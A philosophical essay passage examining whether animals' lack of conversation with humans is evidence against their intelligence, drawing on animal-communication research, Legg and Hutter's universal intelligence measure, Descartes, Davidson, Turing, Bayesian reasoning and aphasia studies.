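# Whether the lack of conversation with other species counts against their intelligence

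## What intelligence, communication and conversation mean

Researchers have found learning and problem-solving in species as unlike humans as crows, octopuses and bumblebees, but nobody has yet held a conversation with any of them. Some people take this as evidence that humans are the only intelligent species on Earth. They say the same of dolphins, which have large brains, live in groups whose membership changes, and often whistle to one another. Their argument has the following steps.

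1. An intelligent species would converse with humans.
2. No other species converses with humans.
3. Therefore no other species is intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects step 3 has to reject step 1 or step 2. Step 1 has a long history, going back at least to the seventeenth century, when René Descartes took animals' lack of speech as a sign that they had no minds. Observation alone cannot settle step 1, because its truth depends on what "intelligent" means. Step 2 is less straightforward than it looks, because people confuse three claims when they argue about it: that a species does not converse with humans, that it has no language among its own kind, and that it does not communicate.

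Silence here means the absence of conversation between humans and another species, whatever that species does among its own kind. It bears directly only on the claim about conversation. Conversation takes two parties, so its absence is a fact about the pair. Two human peoples who have never met do not converse, and nobody concludes anything about the intelligence of either. A defender of the inference from silence to low intelligence can reply that such peoples learn to talk to each other soon after they meet, whereas humans have lived beside dogs for thousands of years without conversing. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the failure of efforts to converse rather than on silence itself.

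Each claim also needs its own version of step 1. If the evidence is that dolphins have no language, step 1 must be "an intelligent species would have a language", which is a different and more demanding thesis about what minds need. Someone who supports step 2 with facts about conversation and step 1 with a theory about language is making claims about two different things.

### Communication, language and conversation

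An animal communicates when it uses signals that change what another animal does or knows. In *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, Beecher (2021) describes the standard example, the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A vervet that spots an eagle gives a "cough" call, and the monkeys take cover in dense bushes or near the core of a tree. A "bark" for a leopard sends them out to the tips of branches too weak to bear its weight. A "chutter" for a python brings them together to stand upright around the snake and harass it until it leaves. A blow that drives off a rival also changes another animal's behaviour, but it isn't a signal because it works by force, whereas natural selection has shaped a growl to work by being heard.

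Biologists disagree about whether signals exist to pass on information or to manipulate the receiver. Manipulation is the more cautious idea, and *Why language really is not a communication system* quotes a definition that follows it, in which a signal is "any act or structure which alters the behaviour of other organisms". The phrase "does or knows" covers both views. Other species communicate on either view, so an inference that assumes they do not communicate fails at step 2.

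Language is a system that combines learned units by rules to express an open-ended range of meanings. No wild animal offers an uncontested example. One of the nearest candidates is the Japanese tit, a small songbird. It has a call that researchers label ABC, which warns of a threat, and another labelled D, which summons other birds. It also gives the two together, and listeners respond as if they had heard "threat, come here". *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* points out that this sequence meets two conditions that human sentences meet: its parts have meanings, and the meaning of the whole comes from the meanings of the parts. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, is more cautious, and finds open questions and rival explanations behind claims of this kind about birds and primates. Even if the tit's sequence meets both conditions,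 one such combination is far from an open-ended range of meanings.

Beecher's main reason for not calling animal communication systems "language" is that they lack that range, which linguists call productivity. A vervet can signal that there is a leopard, but it can't warn that a leopard is coming from the west while a python hides in the bushes to the east. Lists of the different things a species can signal usually stop at about 25. The honeybee's dance tells other bees the direction and distance of a target. By the two estimates Beecher cites, it carries between 7.4 and 14.9 bits, or roughly 170 to 30,000 distinguishable messages, all about location.

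Beecher's provisional answer on wild animals is that none of their natural systems amounts to a simple language. That answer may change, since *Utterance evolution*, published in May 2026, describes a decade of animal research that has unsettled older views about which language capacities are unique to humans. Beecher also gives a provisional yes to a separate question, whether some animals can learn a simplified human language from people. If he is right, those animals have abilities that their own signals do not reveal, which is a bigger problem for inferring low intelligence from a lack of conversation. He explains the gap between their abilities and their signals by social life. He argues that a language is useful only where signaller and receiver have nearly the same interests across many activities, as he thinks human hunter-gatherers did, and he doubts that members of any other species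 have depended on each other that much. A species could therefore be intelligent enough for language but lack one because its members do not trust each other enough.

Conversation is an exchange on more than one subject in which each side responds to the meaning of what the other has just signalled. Requiring more than one subject excludes many interactions, such as an encounter with a humpback whale known as Twain in Southeast Alaska, which McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*. The day before, they had recorded a "whup", which researchers think humpbacks use to keep in contact, from a group of nine whales that included her. They played it from an underwater speaker 38 times in 20 minutes, adjusting the timing to her behaviour, and recorded 36 whups from Twain, who stayed within about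 100 metres of the boat. They recorded none in the 20 minutes before or after. Observers who did not know what the speaker was playing judged that she was at first engaged, then agitated, and finally moving away.

Twain took turns with the recording played from the boat, and the timing of her calls suggests that she was attending to it. But the exchange used only one type of call, and the people playing it had only a rough idea of what it meant, so this was turn-taking on one subject at most.

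Turn-taking is common among animals. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* lists it in whales, dolphins, bats, elephants, insects and more than 100 species of birds, sometimes with gaps as short as the 200 milliseconds typical of human talk. Unlike human replies, however, animals' replies vary little in content from one turn to the next. Pika, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Taking turns*, treat cooperative turn-taking as the foundation of human language, but warn that flawed methods have often spoiled comparisons between species.

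### What would count as intelligence

Whether step 1 is true depends on the definition of intelligence. Definitions fall into four broad families, which differ sharply on what a lack of conversation implies about a species' intelligence.

One family of definitions ties intelligence to performance on tests made for humans. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. These tests have always relied on words. Alfred Binet's original 1905 test included naming parts of the body and defining words, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2026) traces how educational systems, especially in English-speaking countries, came to favor written answers to prearranged questions. A dolphin cannot answer the verbal questions or follow the instructions for the parts that need no words. On such definitions, Step 1 is nearly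 true, but only because they already include language.

The psychologist David Wechsler thought Binet's intelligence tests were unfair to deaf people and to those who did not speak the language of the test, so he added non-verbal problems. He treated the language barrier as a fault in the test, not as evidence of low intelligence. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for deaf people needs a further argument to reject it for dolphins.

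The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam explain in *What is intelligent life?* why the human standard seems so natural. In people, speech, planning, counting and an understanding of other minds develop together, so a stranger who talks in complex sentences can almost certainly plan dinner as well. Speech is good evidence of the other abilities because it is, in their words, "a sign of a human". But this correlation holds within one species. It doesn't justify expecting the same set of abilities in a sea otter, or inferring from the lack of one that the others are missing. Desmond and Haslam also conclude that intelligence is a label that people apply by their own standards, and that it doesn't refer to any single thing. This conclusion goes further than their evidence about correlated traits requires, and it would also undercut anyone who wanted to say that dolphins *are* intelligent.

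Another tradition judges intelligence by flexible problem-solving. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined it as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) give an example in *NSF Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting hosted by the US National Science Foundation. Observers have seen *Octopus vulgaris* switch to hunting at night when a daytime predator is nearby, but keep its usual hours when nearby predators hunt both day and night, so that switching would gain it nothing. On Bingham's definition, talking to a human is one new problem among many, and most animals have never had a reason to attempt it, so their silence is weak evidence against their intelligence. Failure would be stronger evidence in an animal that people had raised, taught and rewarded for talking.

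Other definitions equate intelligence with how well a creature fits its surroundings. S. S. Colvin, another psychologist, called a person intelligent insofar as he has learned, or can learn, to adjust to his environment. If this is widened to any adaptation to an ecological niche, an animal's silence towards humans no longer matters, because most animals' niches don't include humans. But almost everything then counts as intelligent. Desmond and Haslam remark that grasses have flourished across the globe without planning anything. Pothos and Widdows suggest a way to narrow the definition. They credit pigeons' ability to find their way home over more than 100 kilometres to the species, which evolved it, rather than to the individual bird, much as nobody calls a person clever for learning to walk. Gogola and colleagues likewise hold that an animal that excels only at foraging might not count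 as intelligent, however well it survives.

The best working definition, which combines most of what the others get right, comes from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*. They drew it from what ten expert definitions of human intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Requiring a wide range of environments excludes specialised foragers, while "agent" includes animals and machines. Reasoning, learning and planning count because they help an agent achieve its goals, and capacities that humans lack might count for the same reason. Astronomers who search for intelligent life elsewhere in practice look for technology, a much narrower target because it is only one possible product of this ability.

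Legg and Hutter deliberately gave language no special place in this definition. They needed a way to tell any agent its goal, and they chose reward, as animal trainers do, over verbal instruction, because even a dog or a cat does not understand verbal instruction well. They also discuss the Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. They report the common criticism that an intelligent machine could still fail, because the test requires a detailed model of human knowledge and habits. Step 1 of the inference is in effect the opposite claim, applied to animals.

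### Putting a number on goal achievement

Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, or policy: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action.
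- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the odds of what the agent will perceive next, including a reward between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer.
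- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The environments in E are weighted because E is infinite, and a finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data should be preferred. They illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects outright the step from Occam's razor to a definition of intelligence.

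As a simple example, suppose the sum covers only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose also that the third environment is conversation with humans.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | A's weighted reward | Agent B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
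| Escaping a new predator | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Conversing with humans | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | **0.625** | | **0.425** |

Agent B converses perfectly but still scores lower than A, because it finds food badly and food has four times the weight of conversation. If A could not converse at all, its total would fall only to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but in general, getting zero reward in one environment lowers an agent's total by at most that environment's weight.

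A defender of step 1 has two replies. The first is that the abilities behind conversation, such as learning a partner's conventions, would also raise an agent's reward in many other environments, so a failure to converse predicts failures elsewhere. That may well be true, but we need evidence from animals that these abilities go together. The second is that an agent with a very high score would do well in most environments of moderate complexity, and would therefore learn to converse if someone rewarded it for doing so. This is correct, so an animal that persistently fails under good teaching can't be at the top of the scale, though it could still be in the middle. The second reply doesn't apply to an animal that no one has taught, because that animal has no score for conversation, which is different from having a low one.

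Nobody can calculate the real measure, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest for something, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will never stop and which are merely slow. Legg and Hutter suggest practical substitutes, such as a measure of complexity that also counts running time, or a test on a large random sample of environments. They decline to place even humans on their scale, and remark that people, whose brains specialise in human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

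The choice of reference machine is a deeper difficulty. Changing the machine alters every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that on another machine conversation has the shortest program and finding food has the longest, so their weights swap. Agent A now totals 0.3625 and agent B, the better talker, totals 0.6875. If the other two environments kept their original weights, conversation would need a weight above 0.375 for B to score higher.

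Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to have little effect on the scores of highly capable machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without this limit the choice can severely distort the score. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, they construct a reference machine that puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. With a reference machine built for the do-nothing policy, that policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They regard such machines as unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one, and they conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

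*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less decide almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A world that contains a human speaker would surely need a long program, as would a world full of other dolphins with shifting loyalties, so the real weight of each would be far smaller than 0.125. A person who thinks that the formula undervalues conversation therefore has a point, but the same reasoning implies that it undervalues dolphin society too. The formula cannot prove that conversation matters little, because someone who thinks it matters a great deal can pick a machine that gives it a large weight. That person does have to state the weight openly and defend it.

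### Whether a definition helps at all

Some neuroscientists doubt that defining intelligence is worthwhile. The NSF meeting in 2023 brought together specialists on animals from octopuses to macaques, and in their 2025 report Gogola and colleagues asked whether the effort is useful to neuroscience or "an ill-posed and distracting question". They could not say for certain, but thought the pursuit essential to understanding the brain. They printed a table of competing definitions, drawn from a collection of at least 71 that Legg and Hutter had compiled. They endorsed none of them, but adopted the goal-achievement definition for coherence.

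Intelligence is hard to define across distant species, partly because it does not match physical measurements of brains. Crows perform some tasks about as well as some primates despite having much smaller brains, and octopuses have roughly two thirds of their neurons outside the central nervous system. Test results are also hard to interpret. Gogola and colleagues suggest that when an octopus fails a test, the experimenters may not have found the right question for an animal with such different senses and motives. A year and a half later, Pothos and Widdows still saw no definitive theory of intelligence and chose to work without a definition.

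If the doubters are right that "intelligence" has no settled meaning, the argument from silence is weakened more than the arguments against it. Concluding that no other species is intelligent requires a settled meaning of the word and a line that every other animal falls below. A biologist needs neither to report that an octopus changed its hunting hours to avoid one predator and not another.

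## Arguments that a mind needs language, and how much silence proves

Anyone who infers low intelligence from silence needs a reason to think that an intelligent animal would talk. Philosophers have offered two. The first, whose classic source is Descartes, is that speech is the natural sign of thought, so a thinking animal would sooner or later speak. The second, more radical reason is that there is no thought without language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument for this claim.

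### Descartes's tests and Montaigne's reply

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and behaved like people, and proposed two tests to tell them apart from real people. The first test is whether they can use language as we do. Someone might build a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. But Descartes thought that no machine could arrange its words in enough ways to reply to whatever people said in front of it, as even the least able person can. The second test is whether they can act well in every kind of situation. He thought a machine might do some things better than any of us but would fail at others, because each of its actions needs a part designed for it, whereas reason is "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion.

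Descartes thought that animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but he argued that they don't speak in a way that shows they understand them. He didn't think the lack of a voice was an obstacle, since people born deaf invent signs. He thought speech needs very little reason, because even the dullest people manage it, and he concluded that animals have no reason at all, rather than less than we have.

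Descartes argued by elimination that animals don't speak because they don't think. According to Robert Lurz's *Animal Minds*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes rejected three other explanations: missing organs, too little intelligence, and immaturity, which explains why human babies don't speak. His argument works only if there are no further explanations, and Lurz reports one that Descartes never considered and that would still allow animals to think. Marc Hauser and colleagues, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, proposed that animals lack recursion, the ability to build a potentially endless number of expressions from a limited stock.

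Descartes rejected the idea that animals speak languages we do not understand. Many animals have organs like ours, he said, so if they had a language "they could as easily communicate their thoughts to us as to their fellows". In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*, he argued similarly that dogs show us their passions, so they would also show us their thoughts if they had any.

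Animals' ability to convey passions is a poor guide to whether they could convey thoughts, because passions are much easier to convey. Two travellers with no common language can quickly show each other that they are hungry or afraid, but to explain their plans for next spring they need a shared code, which takes time and cooperation to develop. Descartes's own example supports this, since he wrote that deaf people make themselves understood to companions who have the leisure to learn their signs. Few wild animals have had human companions with the time to learn theirs.

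Scholars disagree about how much Descartes meant to deny animals. Sankey (2010), in *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research*, reads the language test as a claim about evidence. On this reading, speech would show that an animal has a mind, and without speech we lack that sign. This is milder than Descartes's statement that animals have no reason at all. In *Brute to the Brutes* (1978), John Cottingham argued that there is no evidence that Descartes held the "monstrous thesis" that animals feel nothing. In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes allowed that someone might conjecture that animals have much less perfect thoughts, because their organs resemble ours. He objected that they would then have immortal souls, and that if some animals had them, all would, including oysters and sponges. This objection does not rule out the conjecture for readers who don't think that thought requires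 an immortal soul.

The action test has held up better than the language test. It is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and an animal can take it without talking to anyone. Animals have had some success with it. Lurz describes honeybees that learned to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had come from. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the matching smell, so they had learned something more general than matching colours.

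Descartes also argued that an animal's uneven abilities prove it has no mind, comparing it to a clock, which keeps time better than a person but does nothing else. Humans have uneven abilities too. Kristin Andrews and Susana Monsó's *Animal Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes a chimpanzee, Ayumu, who was much faster and more accurate than people on a working memory test, yet nobody concludes from this that people lack minds. Unevenness is a matter of degree, and it can show that an animal's intelligence is narrow without showing that it has none.

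Michel de Montaigne answered the argument from silence decades before Descartes published it. In his *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, a 1580 essay against human pride, he asked why the defect that prevents communication between us and animals may not be "in our part as well as theirs." He wrote that we understand animals no better than they understand us, so they may think us beasts for the same reason we think them beasts. He thought it no wonder that we don't understand animals when we don't understand a Basque speaker.

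The same reply applies to the Basque example as to the case of two peoples who have never met, since a Frenchman who settles among Basques will learn their language. Montaigne also went further than his evidence when he declared that animals have full communication among themselves. His example, a horse that recognises anger in one kind of bark and ignores another, shows communication that falls far short of language.

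### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

Davidson's example is a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. Most of us would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, and Andrews and Monsó explain why Davidson would not. We can't tell whether the dog thinks of the tree as the oldest one in the yard, the best-smelling one or the one the cat climbed last time. Beliefs also depend on other beliefs. To believe that something is a tree, a creature needs other beliefs, such as that trees grow and have leaves. Davidson thought we could never establish that the dog has them, because it can't speak.

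Andrews and Monsó reply that we face similar problems when we attribute beliefs to other people. Controlled experiments can also narrow down how an animal sees the world much further than Davidson allowed. And the dog may think in different categories from ours, perhaps seeing the cat as a thing to chase rather than as a mammal that meows.

The difficulty so far is about what an observer can know, but Davidson's main argument is about the dog itself. Lurz sets out the argument in two premises.

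1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. He also held that every other kind of thought depends on belief, so such a creature would have no thoughts either.

Davidson defended premise 1 with an example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, reach in, and find nothing. He thought you are surprised because you realise that your belief was false, and that realising this requires the idea of a belief. He defended premise 2 by considering how anyone could get that idea. To have it, he thought, you must grasp that the world is a certain way whatever you believe about it. You could learn this only by comparing your view of a thing with someone else's, which he called triangulation, and he thought that this requires language.

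Premise 1 is the weaker of the two, because a creature can be surprised without thinking about its own beliefs. Lurz reports an alternative from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, in which a mechanism in the head detects a conflict between the contents of two beliefs, such as "there is a coin in the pocket" and "there is no coin in the pocket". It then raises alertness, widens the eyes and directs attention to the pocket, without having to represent that anyone believes either thing. Babies seem to fit this account. Months before they can speak, they look longer when a screen drops to reveal one toy after they have seen two placed behind it.

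Andrews raised a different objection. Davidson held that every speaker must be able to interpret others by attributing beliefs to them, but Andrews argued that some autistic people speak competently without the skills to do this. If she is right, premise 1 fails as well, because a person who tells you what he thinks surely has beliefs. Bouma defended Davidson in *Radical Interpretation and High-Functioning Autistic Speakers* (2006). Andrews and Radenovic replied in *Speaking Without Interpreting* (2006) with new clinical evidence about a man who, they argued, speaks without interpreting others. Bouma then argued in *High-functioning autistic speakers as Davidsonian interpreters* that this evidence better supports the opposite conclusion. Since both sides cite the same man as evidence, his case cannot settle much, and Carruthers's objection does not depend on it.

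Premise 2 fails if any animal without language can attribute beliefs to another. Andrews and Monsó report that chimpanzees and other apes have passed a false-belief task, which tests whether a subject expects someone to act on a mistaken belief. But Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly argue that a subject could pass by tracking how agents relate to objects, without any concept of belief. Andrews also points out that these experiments test whether apes can predict behaviour, whereas people attribute beliefs mainly to explain it, especially when it is odd. These results therefore make premise 2 doubtful but do not refute it.

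Lurz adds an objection that doesn't depend on evidence from apes. He argues that Davidson's reasoning about the dog shows, at most, that we are not justified in attributing beliefs to a creature without speech. We do so anyway, so it is possible to attribute beliefs from behaviour alone. An animal might do the same, justified or not, and that would be enough for triangulation. Davidson knew that this part of his argument was incomplete. He claimed that the idea of objective truth can come only from a truth shared with others, but wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

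### Couto's reading of Davidson

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson meant only that we can never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. She quotes his remark about monkeys that give alarm cries, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs", and his conclusion that "there probably can't be much thought without language". On this reading, saying that a dog wagging its tail believes its owner is home helps us predict what the dog will do, but we could predict a heat-seeking missile equally well by saying that it believes its target is ahead. Only speech, on this view, gives us grounds to say that a creature acts for a reason and could recognize that it was wrong.

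Some of Davidson's sentences are hard to reconcile with this reading, such as his statement that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature. Couto also considers a more serious problem, which is that Davidson believed all interpretation, even of speech, leaves several readings open. If open readings are a reason to doubt that dogs think, they seem to be a reason to doubt that people do. Couto once answered that speech leaves fewer readings open than behaviour does, but she dropped this answer because it reduces the doubt without removing it. She now replies that language lets us judge a creature by the standards of reason, though she concedes that some readers will find this unconvincing.

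The answer she abandoned seems better to me. We never remove all doubt about other minds, and a scientist who wants to know whether an octopus plans ahead needs only evidence that makes it more or less likely. If Couto is right about Davidson, his argument doesn't support the claim that silent animals are unintelligent. It leaves their minds unconfirmed, and they could still have any level of intelligence.

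Even the stronger version of Davidson's argument would not establish that claim, because its conclusion is about beliefs in a demanding sense, while the working definition of intelligence is about achieving goals. An octopus that hunts at night to avoid a particular predator has solved a problem, whether or not it has what Davidson would call a belief about that predator.

The narrower claim that some thoughts need language survives all these objections. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but cannot expect its master to beat it tomorrow. Florida State University's *Donald Davidson* treats Davidson's argument as a possible defence of that remark. Lurz reports that the philosopher John Searle similarly held that animals without language cannot think about money, marriages or the days of the week. That is plausible, and it would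 leave an animal with fewer thoughts than ours, but it wouldn't follow that the animal handles its own world badly.

### Sankey's dilemma

Sankey presents a dilemma for anyone who holds that a mind requires language. Suppose scientists teach an ape to use language. If the ape already had a mind, a mind does not require language. If it got its mind from the lessons, then before them it had raised young, looked for food, avoided predators and lived with companions without a mind. Sankey finds this hard to accept, since we also recognise minds by what they do in an animal's life. He is agnostic about whether the apes in the language projects of recent decades learned a language, but his argument requires only that an ape could learn one.

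Davidson could take a position between these two options. He thought that a child's words and thoughts develop together as it exchanges responses with a teacher about things they can both see, and that these responses count as words and thoughts only once they are complex enough. An ape might likewise acquire a mind gradually. But to learn at all, the ape has to attend to its teacher, remember signs and connect them with things. Either these abilities count as thought, and some thought came before language, or they don't, and much of what we ordinarily call intelligence does not need thought. In both cases, the ape's silence before its lessons was a poor guide to its abilities.

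### Turing's test and Wittgenstein's lion

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for thinking machines. In *Descartes' influence on Turing*, Abramson (2011) argues that Turing probably knew of Descartes's language test, and that both men meant conversation as nearly certain evidence of something going on inside. They differed about what failure would show. Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a person, and so fail the test. But if a machine could pass, he wrote, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

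Turing claimed that passing his test is sufficient for thinking, not that it is necessary. Similarly, speaking fluent Finnish shows that a person can learn a language, but most people who can learn a language do not speak Finnish. Someone who cites Turing to show that a silent animal does not think is wrongly treating the test as necessary.

Turing had a good reason for the restriction. He pointed out that a man trying to pass for a machine would immediately give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Humans would do no better if dolphins were the judges and the conversation were in whistles.

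Abramson also reads Turing as requiring that a thinking machine's behaviour be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. A machine that only recited answers its programmer had stored would therefore not count as thinking, however well it talked. Critics such as Searle and Ned Block deny that talking well is sufficient for thought, and modern chatbots have made that a practical dispute. Its outcome does not affect the limit on what an animal's silence can prove.

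Wittgenstein suggested that we might be unable to converse with an animal even if it had a language. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Shortly before this, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still does not understand its people. On a natural reading, he means that understanding someone takes a shared way of life as well as a shared vocabulary, and that we don't share enough with lions.

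Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is too strong if taken literally. Lions and people both get hungry, fear injury and look after their young, and a talking lion could presumably tell us that it was hungry. Human observers have worked out roughly what a vervet monkey's eagle call means, although no human lives as a vervet does. A more reasonable claim is that the less two species have in common, the fewer subjects they can discuss. On that view, two species may fail to converse because they live differently, even if both are intelligent and have language.

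### How much silence proves

If silence is neither proof of a missing mind nor irrelevant to it, it must be evidence of some strength. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate that strength. It states how far a new observation should change the probability of a hypothesis:

P(intelligent, given silence) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × u)

- p is the prior, the probability that a species is highly intelligent before anyone takes its silence into account.
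- s is the probability that a highly intelligent species would be silent.
- u is the probability that any other species would be silent.

The result on the left is the posterior, the probability after taking silence into account.

Suppose the prior is 0.3 and a species without high intelligence is certain to be silent, so that u is 1. Setting u to 1 amounts to Turing's assumption that conversation is sufficient evidence of intelligence. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

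Suppose that 300 of 1,000 species are highly intelligent and that the other 700 are all silent. If an intelligent species would be silent with probability 0.9, then 270 of the 300 are silent, and the chance that a silent species is intelligent is 270 in 970, or 0.28. If an intelligent species would be silent with probability only 0.3, the chance is 90 in 790, or 0.11.

| Probability that an intelligent species is silent | Silent intelligent species | All silent species | Posterior |
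|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 970 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 880 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 790 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 |

Silence proves that a species is not intelligent only in the bottom row, which assumes that an intelligent species would always converse with humans. Descartes wrote that thinking animals could tell us their thoughts as easily as they tell each other. He was in effect arguing that an intelligent species has a probability near 0 of being silent. Montaigne's reply supports a figure closer to 1, but no figure would make silence count in favour of animals' intelligence. As long as an intelligent species has some chance of conversing and no other species has any, silence lowers the probability of intelligence at least slightly.

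The prior matters too. Someone who starts with a 0.7 probability that a species is intelligent, perhaps because of how it solves problems, ends at 0.68 if an intelligent species would be silent with probability 0.9, and at 0.41 if that probability is 0.3. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly silence counts as evidence and still disagree about whether dolphins are intelligent.

### What changes the strength of the evidence

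The disagreement about silence is mostly about s, the probability that an intelligent species would be silent. Conversation requires senses that let each side perceive the other's signals, enough shared surroundings to have something to discuss, a motive to talk, and people who try hard enough in the right way. If these conditions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of conversation is about 0.11 and s is about 0.89. Silence would then be the normal result, even though none of the four conditions is very unlikely. To bring s down to 0.3, each condition would need a probability of just over 0.91.

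A species that signals by scent, or at pitches beyond human hearing, may go unnoticed by people who are listening for speech. The mirror test shows how easily this kind of mistake happens. Experimenters mark an animal's forehead and watch whether it uses a mirror to investigate the mark, which they take as a sign of self-recognition. Dogs fail this test, but Andrews and Monsó describe a version with urine samples, in which dogs spent less time sniffing their own scent than that of other dogs. The dogs had some way of recognising themselves, which the mirror test missed because it relies on sight.

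Dogs live in our houses and care about many of the same doors, meals and visitors as we do, while whales and people have much less in common to talk about. Only this part of Wittgenstein's remark holds up. A dog's silence is therefore stronger evidence against its intelligence than a whale's.

An intelligent species may have little interest in talking to us. Motive also matters in the mirror test, because, as Andrews and Monsó point out, an animal must care about a mark before it will respond to it. Gorillas often fail the test, and researchers have linked this to their avoidance of eye contact, which gorillas treat as a threat. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish, passes when the mark looks like a parasite. Trainers can supply a motive to talk with food, but a sceptic can then reply, as Descartes wrote of a magpie that says good-day for a titbit, that the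 animal is expressing only its hope of eating.

How much a species' silence proves depends partly on how hard people have tried to communicate in its own signals. Andrews and Monsó write that twentieth-century researchers put a great deal of effort into teaching great apes forms of linguistic communication, and trace this interest to the value humans place on language. An ape's failure to learn a human code is some evidence about its abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether it could converse with someone who had learned its own calls and gestures. Montaigne's complaint that we understand animals no better than they understand us applies here, though further work can change that.

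In the example with four conditions, suppose that people improve their efforts until the last probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9. If the species is still silent, the posterior falls only from 0.28 to 0.24, because the animals may still lack a motive or a common subject. Failure would be much stronger evidence if the same animals clearly perceived the signals, shared the surroundings and wanted to take part.

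The calculation also assumes that a highly intelligent species could learn to converse, in effect setting the probability of this at 1. If language is a separate talent that some intelligent species lack, the calculation needs a fifth number below 1, and silence is even weaker evidence. People with aphasia, who lose language through brain damage, offer a direct way to test whether language is separate from intelligence.

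## People who think without language and machines that converse

Severe aphasia from a stroke or other brain damage should impair thinking if thinking depends on language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on people with severe aphasia and on healthy brains, and finds no clear evidence that any kind of thinking requires language, at least in adults. The article argues for a position that other researchers have contested.

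### What people with severe aphasia can still do

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005), one of the clearest studies in the review, is about arithmetic. It tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None of them could build a clause. They heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, when guessing would give about 50.

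Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers. The men attempted 40 subtractions of this kind, half of them with negative answers, and 40 similar divisions. They also attempted 90 problems with brackets, 64 of which would come out wrong if they ignored the brackets and calculated from left to right. For example, 12 − (3 + 2) is 7, not 11. In another task they wrote a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and continued until they had ten. Varley and colleagues found that all three men had kept the basic procedures of calculation. They could also solve problems with a nested structure, although they could no longer follow such structure in sentences. Number words can't have helped them much. P.R. could name a quantity only by counting up to it from one, so he could not name zero.

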